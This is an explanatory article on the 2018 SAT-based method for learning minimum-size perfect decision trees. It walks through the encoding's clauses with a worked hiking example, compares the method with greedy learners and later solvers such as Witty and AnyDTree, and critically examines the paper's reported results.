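# Learning optimal decision trees with SAT: the 2018 paper by Narodytska, Ignatiev, Pereira and Marques-Silva

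## The problem: finding the smallest decision tree that fits the data

*Learning Optimal Decision Trees with SAT*, a 2018 paper by Nina Narodytska, Alexey Ignatiev, Filipe Pereira and Joao Marques-Silva, describes a way to find the smallest decision tree that correctly classifies every example in a training set. A decision tree is a classifier that sorts an input by testing one feature at a time. The method translates the search for such a tree into a formula of propositional logic, then runs a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values satisfying the formula or proves that none exist. Narodytska worked at VMware Research in California, and the other three worked at the University of Lisbon. The paper appeared in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI 2018).

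### Trees, paths and size

A decision tree begins at a single node, the root. Each internal node tests one feature and has two branches, one for each outcome, and each leaf is labeled with a class. To classify an input, one starts at the root and follows the branches that match the input's feature values until reaching a leaf, whose label is the predicted class. A path is a route from the root to a leaf.

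Narodytska and her co-authors illustrate the problem with eight examples, each of which might be a day in someone's diary. Four features record whether there was a lecture, a concert, an exhibition or a shopping trip, and the class records whether the person went hiking.

| | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 | e5 | e6 | e7 | e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
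| Expo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hike (class) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This tree classifies all eight correctly:

```
Lecture?
├─ 1: no hike
└─ 0: Concert?
      ├─ 1: no hike
      └─ 0: hike
```

Its size is five, because the paper counts every node, including leaves. No smaller tree fits the data. Examples e1 and e3 have opposite classes and differ only in Lecture, so any correct tree must test Lecture. Examples e3 and e7 have opposite classes and differ only in Concert, so it must also test Concert. The tree therefore needs at least two internal nodes and three leaves. Testing Concert first and Lecture second also gives five nodes, so the smallest tree need not be unique.

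Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues (2024) instead count only internal nodes in *Witty*, a later solver for the same task, so they would give this tree a size of two. Trees rank in the same order under both conventions, since a tree with *s* internal nodes has *s* + 1 leaves and 2*s* + 1 nodes in all, but sizes from one need converting before they can be compared with sizes from the other.

### The task

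The input is a set of *M* training examples. Each has a value of 0 or 1 for each of *K* features and belongs to one of two classes, positive or negative. Examples with identical feature values must belong to the same class. The task is to find a tree with the fewest nodes that puts every example in a leaf labeled with its class. A set of yes/no features can replace any feature with more than two values.

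A tree that classifies every training example correctly is called perfect, and under these assumptions one always exists. Any group that still contains both classes can be split on a feature where two members of opposite class differ. Each split leaves at least one example on each side, so the process ends with at most *M* leaves, or 2*M* − 1 nodes. For the hiking table that limit is 15 nodes, three times as many as needed. Bessiere, Hébrard and O'Sullivan (2009), in *Minimising Decision Tree Size as Combinatorial Optimisation*, had already studied the task of finding the smallest perfect tree, which they called the "Smallest Decision Tree Problem".

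In the 2018 paper's title, "optimal" means having the fewest nodes at zero training error. Much of the literature uses the word differently. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), van der Linden, Vos and colleagues call a tree optimal if it provably scores best on some objective, usually training accuracy, within a given size limit. Such a tree may misclassify training examples, whereas a tree that is optimal in the 2018 sense must classify them all correctly, even if some are noise. A tree that is optimal in either sense may not be the most accurate on new data.

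### Why small trees

Bessiere and colleagues wanted small trees because Occam's razor favours simpler hypotheses and because, in medical diagnosis, each test on a path through the tree may be intrusive or risky. Narodytska and colleagues instead wanted predictions that people could check. They cited the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation and a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, as signs of demand for explanations of what machine-learning models do.

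One response to that demand is to use models that are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read them directly without a separate explanation method. Decision trees are a standard example, since each path from the root to a leaf can be read as a rule. In the hiking tree, the path to the only positive leaf is the rule "if there is no lecture and no concert, then hike", and those two conditions explain why the tree predicted a hike on a given day.

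This works only if the tree is small enough to read, so *Learning Optimal Decision Trees with SAT* presents a way to find the smallest one. Two versions of its abstract describe the link between tree size and rule size differently. In the published PDF, smaller trees "translate directly to smaller rules"; on the IJCAI web page, they "correlate well with smaller rules". The second wording is safer, because minimising the number of nodes limits how long a path can get but doesn't minimise any particular path. For example, a tree of 15 nodes has seven internal nodes. If it is balanced, every path has three tests, but if it is a single long chain, the deepest path has seven. Some of the same authors later studied whether a path makes a good explanation at all.

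### Greedy learners

Most software builds decision trees greedily. Programs such as CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) start at the root, score each feature by how well it separates the classes, split on the best one, and repeat within each resulting subset. They do not revise earlier splits.

The hiking table provides an example of this scoring. CART uses the Gini criterion, which in one common scaling is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positive examples in a group. It is 0 for a group of a single class and 1 for an even mix. The whole table has three positives out of eight and scores 0.94. Splitting on Lecture produces one pure group of four and one group with three positives out of four, so the weighted average is 0.375. Concert would give 0.60, Shop 0.875 and Expo 0.93. A greedy learner therefore splits on Lecture first, then on Concert, which separates the remaining examples and completes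 the five-node tree.

That outcome is fairly common on easy data, but it isn't guaranteed. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) gives the standard counterexample. Suppose there are *n* features, every combination of values occurs once, and the class is positive when exactly one of two particular features equals 1. The smallest tree tests those two features and has four leaves. But splitting on any single feature, relevant or not, leaves both halves exactly half positive, so every split scores zero improvement. Because the scores don't distinguish the two relevant features from the others, a greedy learner may grow a tree with on the order of 2^*n* leaves before it does better than guessing.

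Real data rarely look like this, as Blanc and colleagues concede, so they proved a similar result for monotone functions, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive case negative. For some monotone functions whose smallest tree has *s* leaves, the top-down method needs a number of leaves exponential in *s* to represent the function exactly. These worst cases do not show how far greedy trees exceed the minimum size on ordinary datasets, which can be measured only by finding that minimum.

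### What NP-hardness rules out

Searching over whole trees instead of single splits would find smaller trees that a greedy learner can miss. But with 45 features, there are about 160 trillion ways to choose a shape for a 15-node tree and put a feature at each internal node.

Theory suggests that no algorithm can find the smallest tree quickly in every case. The usual citation for the problem's NP-hardness is *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976). An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the input size would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that still lack them after decades of research. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

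Adler and Heeringa (2005) explain in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* that Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 result concerns a related problem, finding a tree that identifies each of *n* distinct items using the fewest tests on average. Finding the smallest tree consistent with examples of two classes is a different problem and is harder to approximate. For the identification problem, Adler and Heeringa proved that a greedy method, which always picks the test that divides the items most evenly, uses at most ln *n* + 1 times the lowest possible average number of tests. For the two-class problem, they cite work by Hancock and colleagues and by Alekhnovich and colleagues showing that no efficient method can guarantee anything comparable unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. Narodytska and colleagues describe the 1976 result accurately and cite Hancock's 1996 paper beside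 it.

So no method can be both fast and exact on all datasets, assuming the standard conjectures behind the hardness result. A given dataset may still be easy, which depends largely on the size of its smallest tree. Staus and colleagues build on an algorithm whose running time is at most proportional to (6*δDs*)^*s* · *sn*, where *n* is the number of examples, *s* the number of internal nodes in the smallest tree, *D* the largest number of values any feature takes, and *δ* the largest number of features in which two examples differ. Doubling the number of examples only doubles this bound, while adding one internal node multiplies it by more than 6*δDs*. A large dataset may therefore be easier than a small one if its smallest tree has fewer nodes.

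The problem remains hard when only the tree is assumed to be small, even with binary features. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) reviews this line of theory, including Ordyniak and Szeider's proof of that result. If the number of features is also small, the part of the running time that grows explosively depends only on the size of the tree and the number of features.

### SAT and SAT solvers

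SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers usually take formulas in a fixed form. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a set of clauses joined by "and", so that every clause must hold. Consider

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y),

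where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Suppose a solver tries x = false. The first clause then forces y to be true, which breaks the third clause. The solver concludes that x must be true, the second clause forces y to be true, and all three clauses hold. Adding a fourth clause, (¬x ∨ ¬y), would exclude that last possibility, and the solver would report that the formula is unsatisfiable.

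Modern solvers run this cycle of guess, consequence and conflict at great scale. After each conflict, they identify the combination of choices that caused it and add a clause forbidding that combination, so the search never repeats it elsewhere. This technique, called clause learning, entered SAT solvers in the mid-1990s with rel_sat and GRASP, according to *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011). Marques-Silva, later a co-author of the decision-tree paper, was one of GRASP's two creators.

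SAT is itself NP-complete, so translating the tree problem into SAT does not remove its hardness. The reason to do it is practical. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), Hecher, Fichte and colleagues contrast SAT's reputation for worst-case difficulty with solvers that have improved by orders of magnitude since about 2000 and are now used in many areas of technology. These solvers can also prove that a tree is optimal, which a search for ever smaller trees does not do. Janota and Morgado point out in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* that finding an optimal tree includes proving that no smaller one exists. If a formula is satisfiable exactly when a perfect tree of a given size exists, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that there is no perfect tree of that size.

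### The attempt of 2009

Bessiere and colleagues had tried this approach nine years earlier. Their SAT version fixed the shape of the binary tree in advance, so the solver only had to decide which feature each internal node tests. For each leaf and each pair of examples from opposite classes, one clause prevented both examples from reaching that leaf.

Examples e3 and e7 in the hiking table differ only in Concert, and both have Expo = 1. For a leaf reached by answering 0 at nodes 1 and 2, the clause would require node 1 or node 2 to test either Concert, which sends e7 elsewhere, or Expo, which sends both examples elsewhere. The hiking table has 15 such pairs, so a tree with four leaves needs 60 of these clauses.

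The formulas were enormous because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. For trees of depth four, the formula took 27 kilobytes for the Weather dataset, which has 14 examples, and 92 gigabytes for Cancer, which has 569 examples and 3,318 binary features. The formulas also grew with depth, since a complete tree doubles its leaves with each level. The solver could leave surplus nodes unused, but the formula still had to describe them.

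Bessiere and colleagues ran a solver only on the two smallest datasets. On Weather, it found a nine-node tree and proved it smallest in 0.37 seconds. On Mouse, with 70 examples, it found a 15-node tree after 277 seconds, then ran for another five minutes without proving that no smaller tree existed. Narodytska and colleagues later gave the total of 577 seconds as the time the 2009 method took to prove optimality on Mouse, but according to Bessiere and colleagues, the solver did not prove it.

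The second version used constraint programming, a related technique in which variables can take many values and constraints can be more expressive than clauses. The program chose the shape of the tree as well as its tests, up to a maximum number of nodes. Like greedy learners, it tried features with high information gain first, but it picked at random among the best three and restarted after unsuccessful attempts. It stopped after five minutes without improvement.

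This version handled far larger trees, averaging up to 459 nodes on samples of a chess dataset, and its trees were often much smaller than greedy ones. On 5% samples of the Shuttle dataset they averaged 8 nodes, while two greedy programs, WEKA's version of C4.5 and a learner called ITI, averaged 19 and 25 when made to fit the same data perfectly. But this version's trees were only the smallest it had found before it stopped. Bessiere and colleagues also tried computing lower bounds on the nodes still needed, using the same reasoning that shows the hiking tree must test both Lecture and Concert. On samples of the Car dataset this cut the number of dead ends from about 250,000 to under 8,000, but the runs took longer because each bound was slow to compute. They concluded that constraint programming scaled better than SAT, but for trees of any substantial size neither version could prove that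 the tree it had found was the smallest.

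## How the search is written as a SAT problem

Narodytska and colleagues let the solver choose both the shape of the tree and its tests. Their formula grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than the square of that number. The solver uses the formula to determine whether there is a perfect tree with exactly *N* nodes, for a given *N*. To find the smallest tree, a program builds a series of formulas with decreasing *N*.

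One set of clauses in each formula holds only if the variables describe a proper binary tree with *N* nodes. The other set assigns a feature to each internal node and a class to each leaf, and requires the resulting tree to classify every training example correctly.

### Numbering the nodes

The clauses refer to nodes by number. The paper numbers the nodes breadth-first, going level by level from the root and left to right within each level, so the root is node 1. Every internal node has two children, which get consecutive numbers, such as 2 and 3 or 4 and 5. Left children therefore have even numbers, right children have odd numbers, and the number of nodes, *N*, is always odd.

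This order also limits which nodes can be children of node *i*. A child comes after its parent, so its number is at least *i* + 1. Its number is at most 2*i* + 1, because the first *i* nodes have at most 2*i* children between them and the root adds one more node. The formula needs variables only for parent-child pairs within these limits.

In the table below, *i* and *j* are node numbers and *f* is a feature.

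| Variable | True when |
|---|---|
| v(i) | node i is a leaf |
| l(i,j) | node j is the left child of node i |
| r(i,j) | node j is the right child of node i |
| p(j,i) | node i is the parent of node j |
| a(f,j) | node j tests feature f |
| u(f,j) | node j or one of its ancestors tests feature f |
| d0(f,j) | a test above node j keeps out every example with f = 0 |
| d1(f,j) | a test above node j keeps out every example with f = 1 |
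| c(j) | leaf j has the positive class |

### Clauses for the shape

Six constraints ensure that the first four kinds of variable describe a tree. They are numbered as in the paper. The arrow → means "if … then" and ↔ means "exactly when".

1. The root is not a leaf: ¬v(1).
2. A leaf has no left child: v(i) → ¬l(i,j).
3. Left and right children come in pairs: l(i,j) ↔ r(i,j+1).
4. An internal node has exactly one left child: if v(i) is false, exactly one of the variables l(i,j) is true.
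5. The parent variables agree with the child variables: p(j,i) ↔ l(i,j) for even j, and p(j,i) ↔ r(i,j) for odd j.
6. Every node except the root has exactly one parent: for each j > 1, exactly one of the variables p(j,i) is true.

Most of these constraints convert directly into clauses. For example, constraint 2 becomes (¬v(i) ∨ ¬l(i,j)). An "exactly one" condition is harder, because forbidding every pair of variables from being true together takes a number of clauses that grows with the square of the number of variables. The encoding therefore uses sequential counters, a standard technique in which extra variables record a running count.

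With *N* = 5 there are 19 shape variables, and only two assignments satisfy all six constraints. Node 1 must be internal, with nodes 2 and 3 as its children. Nodes 4 and 5 have no possible children, so constraint 4 makes them leaves. Their parent must be either node 2 or node 3, and the other is a leaf.

```
 Topology A        Topology B

     1                 1
    / \               / \
   2   3             2   3
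  / \                   / \
 4   5                 4   5
```

The number of possible tree topologies grows quickly with the number of nodes. According to *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, there are 5 topologies with 7 nodes, 429 with 15 and about 2.7 million with 29.

The parent variables make the constraints easier to state, but the encoding doesn't need them. Alòs, Ansotegui and Torres (2021), in *Interpretable Decision Trees Through MaxSAT*, point out that each one equals a left-child or right-child variable, so a program can use that variable instead and drop constraint 5.

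### Clauses for features and classes

Constraint 10 makes each internal node test exactly one feature, and constraint 11 stops leaves from testing any. Constraint 9 uses the variable u(f,j) to stop a path from testing the same feature twice. This variable is true if node j tests feature f or if u is already true for f at j's parent. In the second case, node j may not test f. A repeated test would send all the remaining examples the same way, so a smallest tree never contains one.

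The harder part is to express which examples can reach which leaf. The 2009 formula fixed the tree's shape, so a clause could list the tests on the way to a leaf. The 2018 formula leaves the shape open, so its clauses must work whether the path to leaf 4 runs through node 2, as in topology A, or through node 3, as in topology B.

The d0 and d1 variables solve this by recording what the path to a node has excluded so far. The paper's word for such an exclusion is "discriminate": a test on the path to a node discriminates an example if it keeps that example from reaching the node. By convention, the left branch of a test always takes the examples with value 0 and the right branch those with value 1. Constraint 7 then defines d0 for every node below the root:

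d0(f,j) ↔ for some possible parent i, [p(j,i) ∧ d0(f,i)] ∨ [a(f,i) ∧ r(i,j)].

The variable d0(f,j) is true exactly when the examples with f = 0 already could not reach node j's parent, or the parent tests f and node j is its right child. Constraint 8 defines d1(f,j) in the same way, for examples with f = 1 and the left child. Both variables are false at the root because no test has excluded any examples yet. Each node inherits its parent's exclusions and adds the one from its parent's test, so the values at a leaf summarise the whole path above it, whatever path the solver chooses.

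Constraints 12 and 13 use these summaries to enforce correct classification. If a leaf is negative, its path must discriminate every positive example, and if it is positive, its path must discriminate every negative one. Example e3 in the hiking table is positive and has Lecture = 0, Concert = 0, Expo = 1 and Shop = 0. For each node j, constraint 12 therefore requires

v(j) ∧ ¬c(j) → d0(Lecture,j) ∨ d0(Concert,j) ∨ d1(Expo,j) ∨ d0(Shop,j).

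This is enough to make the tree classify every example correctly. Every example ends at some leaf, and no test on the path to that leaf excludes it. The variables on the right-hand side are therefore all false for that example at that leaf, so the leaf cannot have the wrong class.

### The hiking table with five nodes

This example uses topology A, with node 1 testing Lecture and node 2 testing Concert. Node 2 is the left child of the root, so d1(Lecture,2) is true, meaning that no example with a lecture reaches node 2. Nodes 4 and 5 inherit this exclusion, and the Concert test adds a second one to each. The three leaves satisfy constraints 12 and 13 as follows.

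| Leaf | Path | Class | Exclusions in force | Examples the path must keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lecture = 1 | negative | d0(Lecture) | e3, e5 and e8 all have Lecture = 0 |
| 4 | Lecture = 0, Concert = 0 | positive | d1(Lecture), d1(Concert) | e1, e2, e4 and e6 have Lecture = 1; e7 has Concert = 1 |
| 5 | Lecture = 0, Concert = 1 | negative | d1(Lecture), d0(Concert) | e3, e5 and e8 all have Concert = 0 |

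The Concert test alone excludes every positive example from leaf 5, since the Lecture test above it excludes none. The tree still satisfies the formula, which limits only the number of nodes. The only other five-node tree that satisfies it has the two tests swapped.

Topology B fails at node 2, which is now a leaf directly below the root on the 0 side. The only exclusion there is d1(f,2), where f is the root's feature. If node 2 is negative, all three positive examples must have f = 1, but e3 has a 1 only for Expo and e5 only for Shop. If node 2 is positive, all five negative examples must have f = 1, but the only feature that equals 1 in both e1 and e2 is Lecture, and e7 has Lecture = 0. For each of the four features, the examples with value 0 therefore include both classes, so no choice of f works.

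The same argument applies to *N* = 3. A three-node tree has one test and two leaves, so node 2 is again a leaf directly below the root. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and five nodes is the minimum.

### Searching downward for the smallest tree

Narodytska et al. choose the first *N* by running the greedy learner ITI and using the size of its tree as an upper bound. The program then lowers *N* by two at a time, building a new formula at each step. Each satisfiable formula yields a smaller perfect tree. When the solver first returns "unsatisfiable", the smallest perfect tree has *N* + 2 nodes.

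That answer directly rules out only perfect trees with exactly *N* nodes, but it also implies that no smaller perfect tree exists. If one did, replacing a leaf with a test of a feature not yet on its path, and giving both new leaves the old leaf's class, would add two nodes without changing any prediction. Repeating this would produce a perfect tree with exactly *N* nodes, which the solver has ruled out. Some leaf always has an unused feature available until the tree tests all *K* features on every path, and that is the largest tree the formula allows.

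A binary search over *N* also works in place of stepping down by two. Alòs and colleagues replace the series of formulas with a single MaxSAT problem that minimizes the number of nodes.

If the solver finds the formula satisfiable, its solution gives a tree that anyone can check against the data. An unsatisfiable result normally has to be taken on trust, but solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, used such proofs for 111 claims that a circuit was the smallest possible.

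### Extra constraints on the numbering

Constraints 1 to 6 do not fully enforce breadth-first order. If nodes 4 and 5 of a nine-node tree are both internal, node 4 should have children 6 and 7, and node 5 should have 8 and 9, but the constraints also allow the reverse. With nine nodes, they allow 16 numbered layouts for 14 topologies, so a solver may have to rule out the same tree twice.

Narodytska and colleagues add constraints that close this gap, although they present them as a way to cut off impossible partial trees early. One new set of variables, λ(t,i), is true when at least *t* of the first *i* nodes are leaves. Another, τ(t,i), is true when at least *t* of them are internal. Each can be built up one node at a time:

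λ(t,i) ↔ λ(t,i−1) ∨ [λ(t−1,i−1) ∧ v(i)].

Each leaf among the first *i* nodes means two fewer children, which lowers the highest number a child of node *i* can have, while each internal node raises the lowest number. If at least *t* of these nodes are leaves, λ(t,i) is true and the left child of node *i* cannot be 2(*i* − *t* + 1). If at least *t* are internal, τ(t,i) is true and the left child cannot be 2(*t* − 1). In a seven-node tree, for example, the children of node 3 could be 4 and 5 or 6 and 7. They must be 4 and 5 if node 2 is a leaf, and 6 and 7 if it is internal.

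Once the solver has decided which of the first *i* nodes are leaves, only one pair of children is left for node *i*. In the paper's experiments, these constraints made the search 10% to 50% faster. The paper limits the number of leaves among the first *i* nodes to *i*/2 rounded down. This is a small error, because a three-node tree has two leaves and the limit allows only one. Alòs and colleagues correct it, though it is harmless because it affects only the last node, which has no children to restrict.

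### The size of the formula

For *K* features, *M* examples and *N* nodes, the number of literals in the formula is of the order of

*K* · *N*² + *M* · *N* · *K*.

The first term comes mainly from constraints 7 to 9, which consider each feature at each node together with each possible parent. The second comes from constraints 12 and 13, which have one clause per example per node, with one literal for each feature. Bessiere and colleagues gave the size of their 2009 formula as

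*K* · *N*² · *M*² + *N* · *K*² + *K* · *N*³.

The *M*² term comes from the clauses for pairs of examples. It makes little difference on the hiking table, where the newer method needs 8 × 5 = 40 classification clauses for a five-node tree and the older one needs 15 × 3 = 45 for a tree with three leaves. But doubling the examples in each class would double the newer method's count and quadruple the older one's. The *K*² term came from clauses forbidding every pair of features at a node. Sequential counters avoid the need for these pairwise clauses.

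The 2018 paper compares the sizes of the formulas for trees of depth four.

| Dataset | Examples in 2009 | 2009 formula | 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 14 | 27 KB | 190 KB |
| Mouse | 70 | 3.5 MB | 1.2 MB |
| Car | 1,728 | 842 MB | 4.1 MB |
| Income (10% sample) | about 3,000 | 354 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Cancer | 569 | 92 GB | 5.2 MB |

The new formula is seven times larger than the old one on Weather. With so few examples, the old formula has few pairs to list, while the new one must still encode every possible tree shape. A complete tree of depth four has 31 nodes, and Weather has 10 features, so the *K* · *N*² term is 9,610 and the *M* · *N* · *K* term is 4,340.

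The Cancer row almost certainly compares formulas built from different datasets. The 2009 dataset had 3,318 binary features, while the Cancer dataset elsewhere in the 2018 paper has 89 features and 683 examples. With the 2009 data, constraints 12 and 13 alone would need about 17 million literals even for a nine-node tree, the smallest that reaches depth four, which would not fit in 5.2 megabytes. The 2018 paper's claim that its formula can be 1,000 times smaller depends on this row. The Car row is a better guide because that dataset has 1,728 examples and 21 features in both papers, and the 2018 formula for it is about 200 times smaller.

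### Extensions

The paper briefly describes how to lift three of its restrictions. The simplest is the limit of two classes. To allow more, a leaf of one class must discriminate the examples of all the others. Alòs and colleagues encode this by giving each leaf one variable per class, exactly one of which must be true.

For features with more than two values, Narodytska and colleagues suggest one-hot encoding, with one yes/no feature per value. Bessiere and colleagues created two binary features per value, one for "equals *v*" and one for "at most *v*", so a feature with four values became eight. Extra features enlarge the formula, which grows in proportion to *K*, and the trees can grow as well. *SAT-Based Approach for Learning Optimal Decision Trees with Non-Binary Features* (Shati, Cohen and McIlraith, 2021) gives the example of a bank that approves three of six transaction types. A one-hot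 tree needs three tests in a row to separate them, while a tree that can send any set of types down one branch needs only one.

Shati and colleagues also handle numeric features without converting them to binary ones. Their variables record whether each example goes left or right at each node. They sort the examples by the feature a node tests, and the clauses require a single cut point in that order, with lower values going left and higher values going right.

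Finally, examples with the same feature values must share a class, since otherwise every formula is unsatisfiable. Narodytska and colleagues suggest letting the tree misclassify some examples, but note that this makes the optimisation problem harder. *Learning Optimal Decision Trees with MaxSAT and its Integration in AdaBoost*, by Hu, Siala and colleagues, does this by adding one variable per example. Constraints 12 and 13 apply to an example only if its variable is true, and a MaxSAT solver makes as many of these variables true as it can.

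## How large a problem it solves, and how accurate the trees are

The 2018 formula grows only in proportion to the number of examples, but a solver still has to search for a solution. Narodytska and colleagues tested the SAT solver Glucose 3 on five small datasets, random samples of eight larger ones, and 16 datasets that they had cut down to a few features. The solver had 1,000 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for each problem. They compared the resulting trees with those from the greedy learner ITI.

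### The 2018 experiments

The solver finished all five small datasets, and the slowest, Mouse, took 12.94 seconds. Narodytska and colleagues give 577.27 seconds for the 2009 encoding, but the comparison is loose because the two runs used different machines. On Mux6, ITI built a tree with 35 nodes where 15 are enough, and on Weather it used 13 where 9 are enough. On the other three datasets, ITI had already found a smallest tree.

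For the larger datasets, the authors drew 20 random samples at each of several sampling rates. The table shows some of the results, with tree sizes and accuracies averaged over only the samples that the solver finished, which were the easier ones. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a tree classifies correctly.

| Sample | Examples | Features | Solved, of 20 | Nodes, ITI | Nodes, smallest tree | Test accuracy, ITI | Test accuracy, smallest tree |
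|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5% | 86 | 21 | 20 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Car, 10% | 172 | 21 | 3 | 33.7 | 23.7 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Cancer, 10% | 44 | 89 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Cancer, 25% | 112 | 89 | 3 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shuttle, 10% | 1,450 | 691 | 9 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Australian, 10% | 69 | 1,163 | 1 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Backache, 40% | 72 | 475 | 3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

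Doubling the size of the Car samples cut the number solved from 20 to 3. The solver did better on Shuttle, even with eight times as many examples, because the smallest trees there have only about 12 nodes.

The accuracy results are poor. In the paper's 16 settings, the smallest trees were less accurate than ITI's in 12, equally accurate in one and more accurate in three. ITI was ahead by 0.08 or more in seven settings, so Narodytska and colleagues are generous in calling the two similar on most benchmarks. They attribute both learners' low scores to the small training samples, and point out that the accuracy of the smallest trees for Car rose from 0.47 to 0.55 when the sample size doubled. But that compares an average over 20 samples with an average over three, and ITI's accuracy on the same samples did not improve.

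Small samples also do not easily explain scores far below 0.5 on a two-class problem. On Backache, reversing every prediction of the smallest trees would have raised their accuracy from 0.17 to 0.83. The Cancer scores are hard to reconcile with later work. Hu and colleagues, using a version of the dataset with the same 683 examples and 89 features, reached about 94% accuracy on held-out examples with trees only two tests deep. They trained on 80% of the data, but it would be surprising if trees trained on 112 examples did no better than chance. The 2018 accuracy figures may contain an error, and they are weak evidence for or against small trees.

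In the last experiment, the authors kept all the examples but only the most informative features, accepting a loss of up to 15% in training accuracy. They report 16 datasets that the solver then finished, each within 200 seconds. Most of the reduction in tree size came from dropping features. ITI's tree for Car fell from 95 nodes to 19 when the features were cut from 21 to 8, and the solver proved that 19 was the minimum for the reduced data. ITI had already found a smallest tree for seven of the 16 datasets. The solver took about a millisecond on Shuttle's 14,500 examples, but only five features remained, and five yes/no features can distinguish at most 32 examples. The largest tree that the solver proved to be minimal had 35 nodes, for Cancer with nine features.

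### Later solvers for the same task

Janota and Morgado repeated the test in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* (2020), using the original 2018 program and samples that Narodytska supplied. The 20% samples had 136 examples on average, and the 50% samples had 357. The time limit was again 1,000 seconds.

| Method | 20% samples solved, of 754 | 50% samples solved, of 709 |
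|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 program | 394 | 249 |
| 2018 encoding, new program | 457 | 337 |
| 2018 encoding, new program, topologies split | 473 | 345 |
| Path encoding | 458 | 339 |
| Path encoding, depth first | 519 | 352 |

Using the same tree encoding, the new program solved 63 more of the 20% samples. Janota and Morgado attribute this to a newer SAT solver, CaDiCaL, and a different way of writing "exactly one" conditions as clauses. Their program also used binary search over the number of nodes and took its starting size from a different greedy learner, which may also have helped.

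Their own encoding describes a tree by its paths, ordered from left to right. Each path has a variable for every step, recording whether it turns left or right. Further variables record how much of each path is shared with the one before it, which guarantees that the paths fit together into a tree. This encoding needs classification clauses only for leaves, about half as many as the 2018 encoding, which has them for every node that might be a leaf. However, it solved just one more of the 20% samples than the 2018 encoding did in the same program.

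Changing the objective helped more. The depth-first version finds the lowest possible depth, then the fewest nodes at that depth. A deeper tree may have fewer nodes, so the result is not necessarily a smallest tree. On one medical dataset, this version found a tree of depth 6 with 29 nodes, while a greedy learner produced one of depth 11 with 37 nodes. The searches for a smallest tree ran out of time on that dataset.

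Part of the difficulty is the number of topologies. In a tree with *s* internal nodes, one is the root and the other *s* − 1 can divide between the left and right subtrees in any way. The number of topologies *C*(*s*) is therefore

*C*(*s*) = *C*(0) · *C*(*s* − 1) + *C*(1) · *C*(*s* − 2) + … + *C*(*s* − 1) · *C*(0), with *C*(0) = 1.

These are the Catalan numbers. Each extra internal node multiplies the count by a factor that approaches four, and at 31 nodes there are 9,694,845 topologies, not counting the choice of features. But Janota and Morgado found that the solver could have trouble even at nine nodes, where there are only 14 topologies. They therefore fixed the upper part of the tree and ran the solver separately on each possible upper part, which raised the 2018 encoding's total from 457 to 473. Large trees were still difficult. At 29 nodes, the depth-first version finished a handful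 of samples, the original program finished one, and the 2018 encoding in the new program finished none.

Staus and colleagues built a solver, Witty, that doesn't use SAT. It starts with a single leaf and picks a training example that the current tree misclassifies. It then tries every insertion of one test and one new leaf that makes the tree classify that example correctly. Each leaf has a "witness", an example that later insertions may not move to another leaf, and this rules out much of the search. If Witty finds no perfect tree with *s* internal nodes, it raises *s* by one and starts again.

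They compared Witty with the SAT encodings and with MurTree, a dynamic programming solver. For each possible test at the root, MurTree solves the two resulting groups of examples separately and stores the answers, because the same group often recurs. With an hour for each of 700 samples from 35 datasets, Witty solved 388, MurTree 371, the 2018 encoding in Janota and Morgado's program 331, and the path encoding 305. Excluding samples that both finished within a second, Witty was 61 times as fast as the 2018 encoding on average and 25 times at the median. Much of this speed came from refinements such as lower bounds on the number of tests still needed. Without these refinements, Witty solved only 222 samples.

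Witty's lead over MurTree is less clear-cut, since it solved 47 samples that MurTree did not but failed on 30 that MurTree solved. Witty did best on numeric features with many distinct values, which MurTree and the SAT encodings must first convert into many yes/no features. MurTree found larger trees, with up to 20 internal nodes (41 nodes in total), compared with 16 (33 in total) for Witty.

Witty gives no tree until it has finished. *AnyDTree*, a bachelor's thesis by Hosu (2025) at Delft University of Technology, describes a solver that quickly builds a perfect tree and then keeps shrinking it. On 70 of Witty's samples, with an hour for each sample, Witty proved that its tree was the smallest possible for 43 and AnyDTree did so for 38, but the difference was not statistically significant. AnyDTree found a tree of the minimum size for 43 samples, but did not always prove that it was the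 smallest. The largest tree it proved minimal, on 141 examples from the Haberman dataset, had 28 internal nodes, or 57 nodes in all.

In these runs, on the 46 samples for which either solver had proved the minimum, CART's greedy trees had on average 31% more internal nodes than necessary. AnyDTree reduced the excess to 18% within ten seconds and 2% within the hour. The gap could be different on the 24 harder samples, where the minimum is still unknown.

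### The objection to perfect fit

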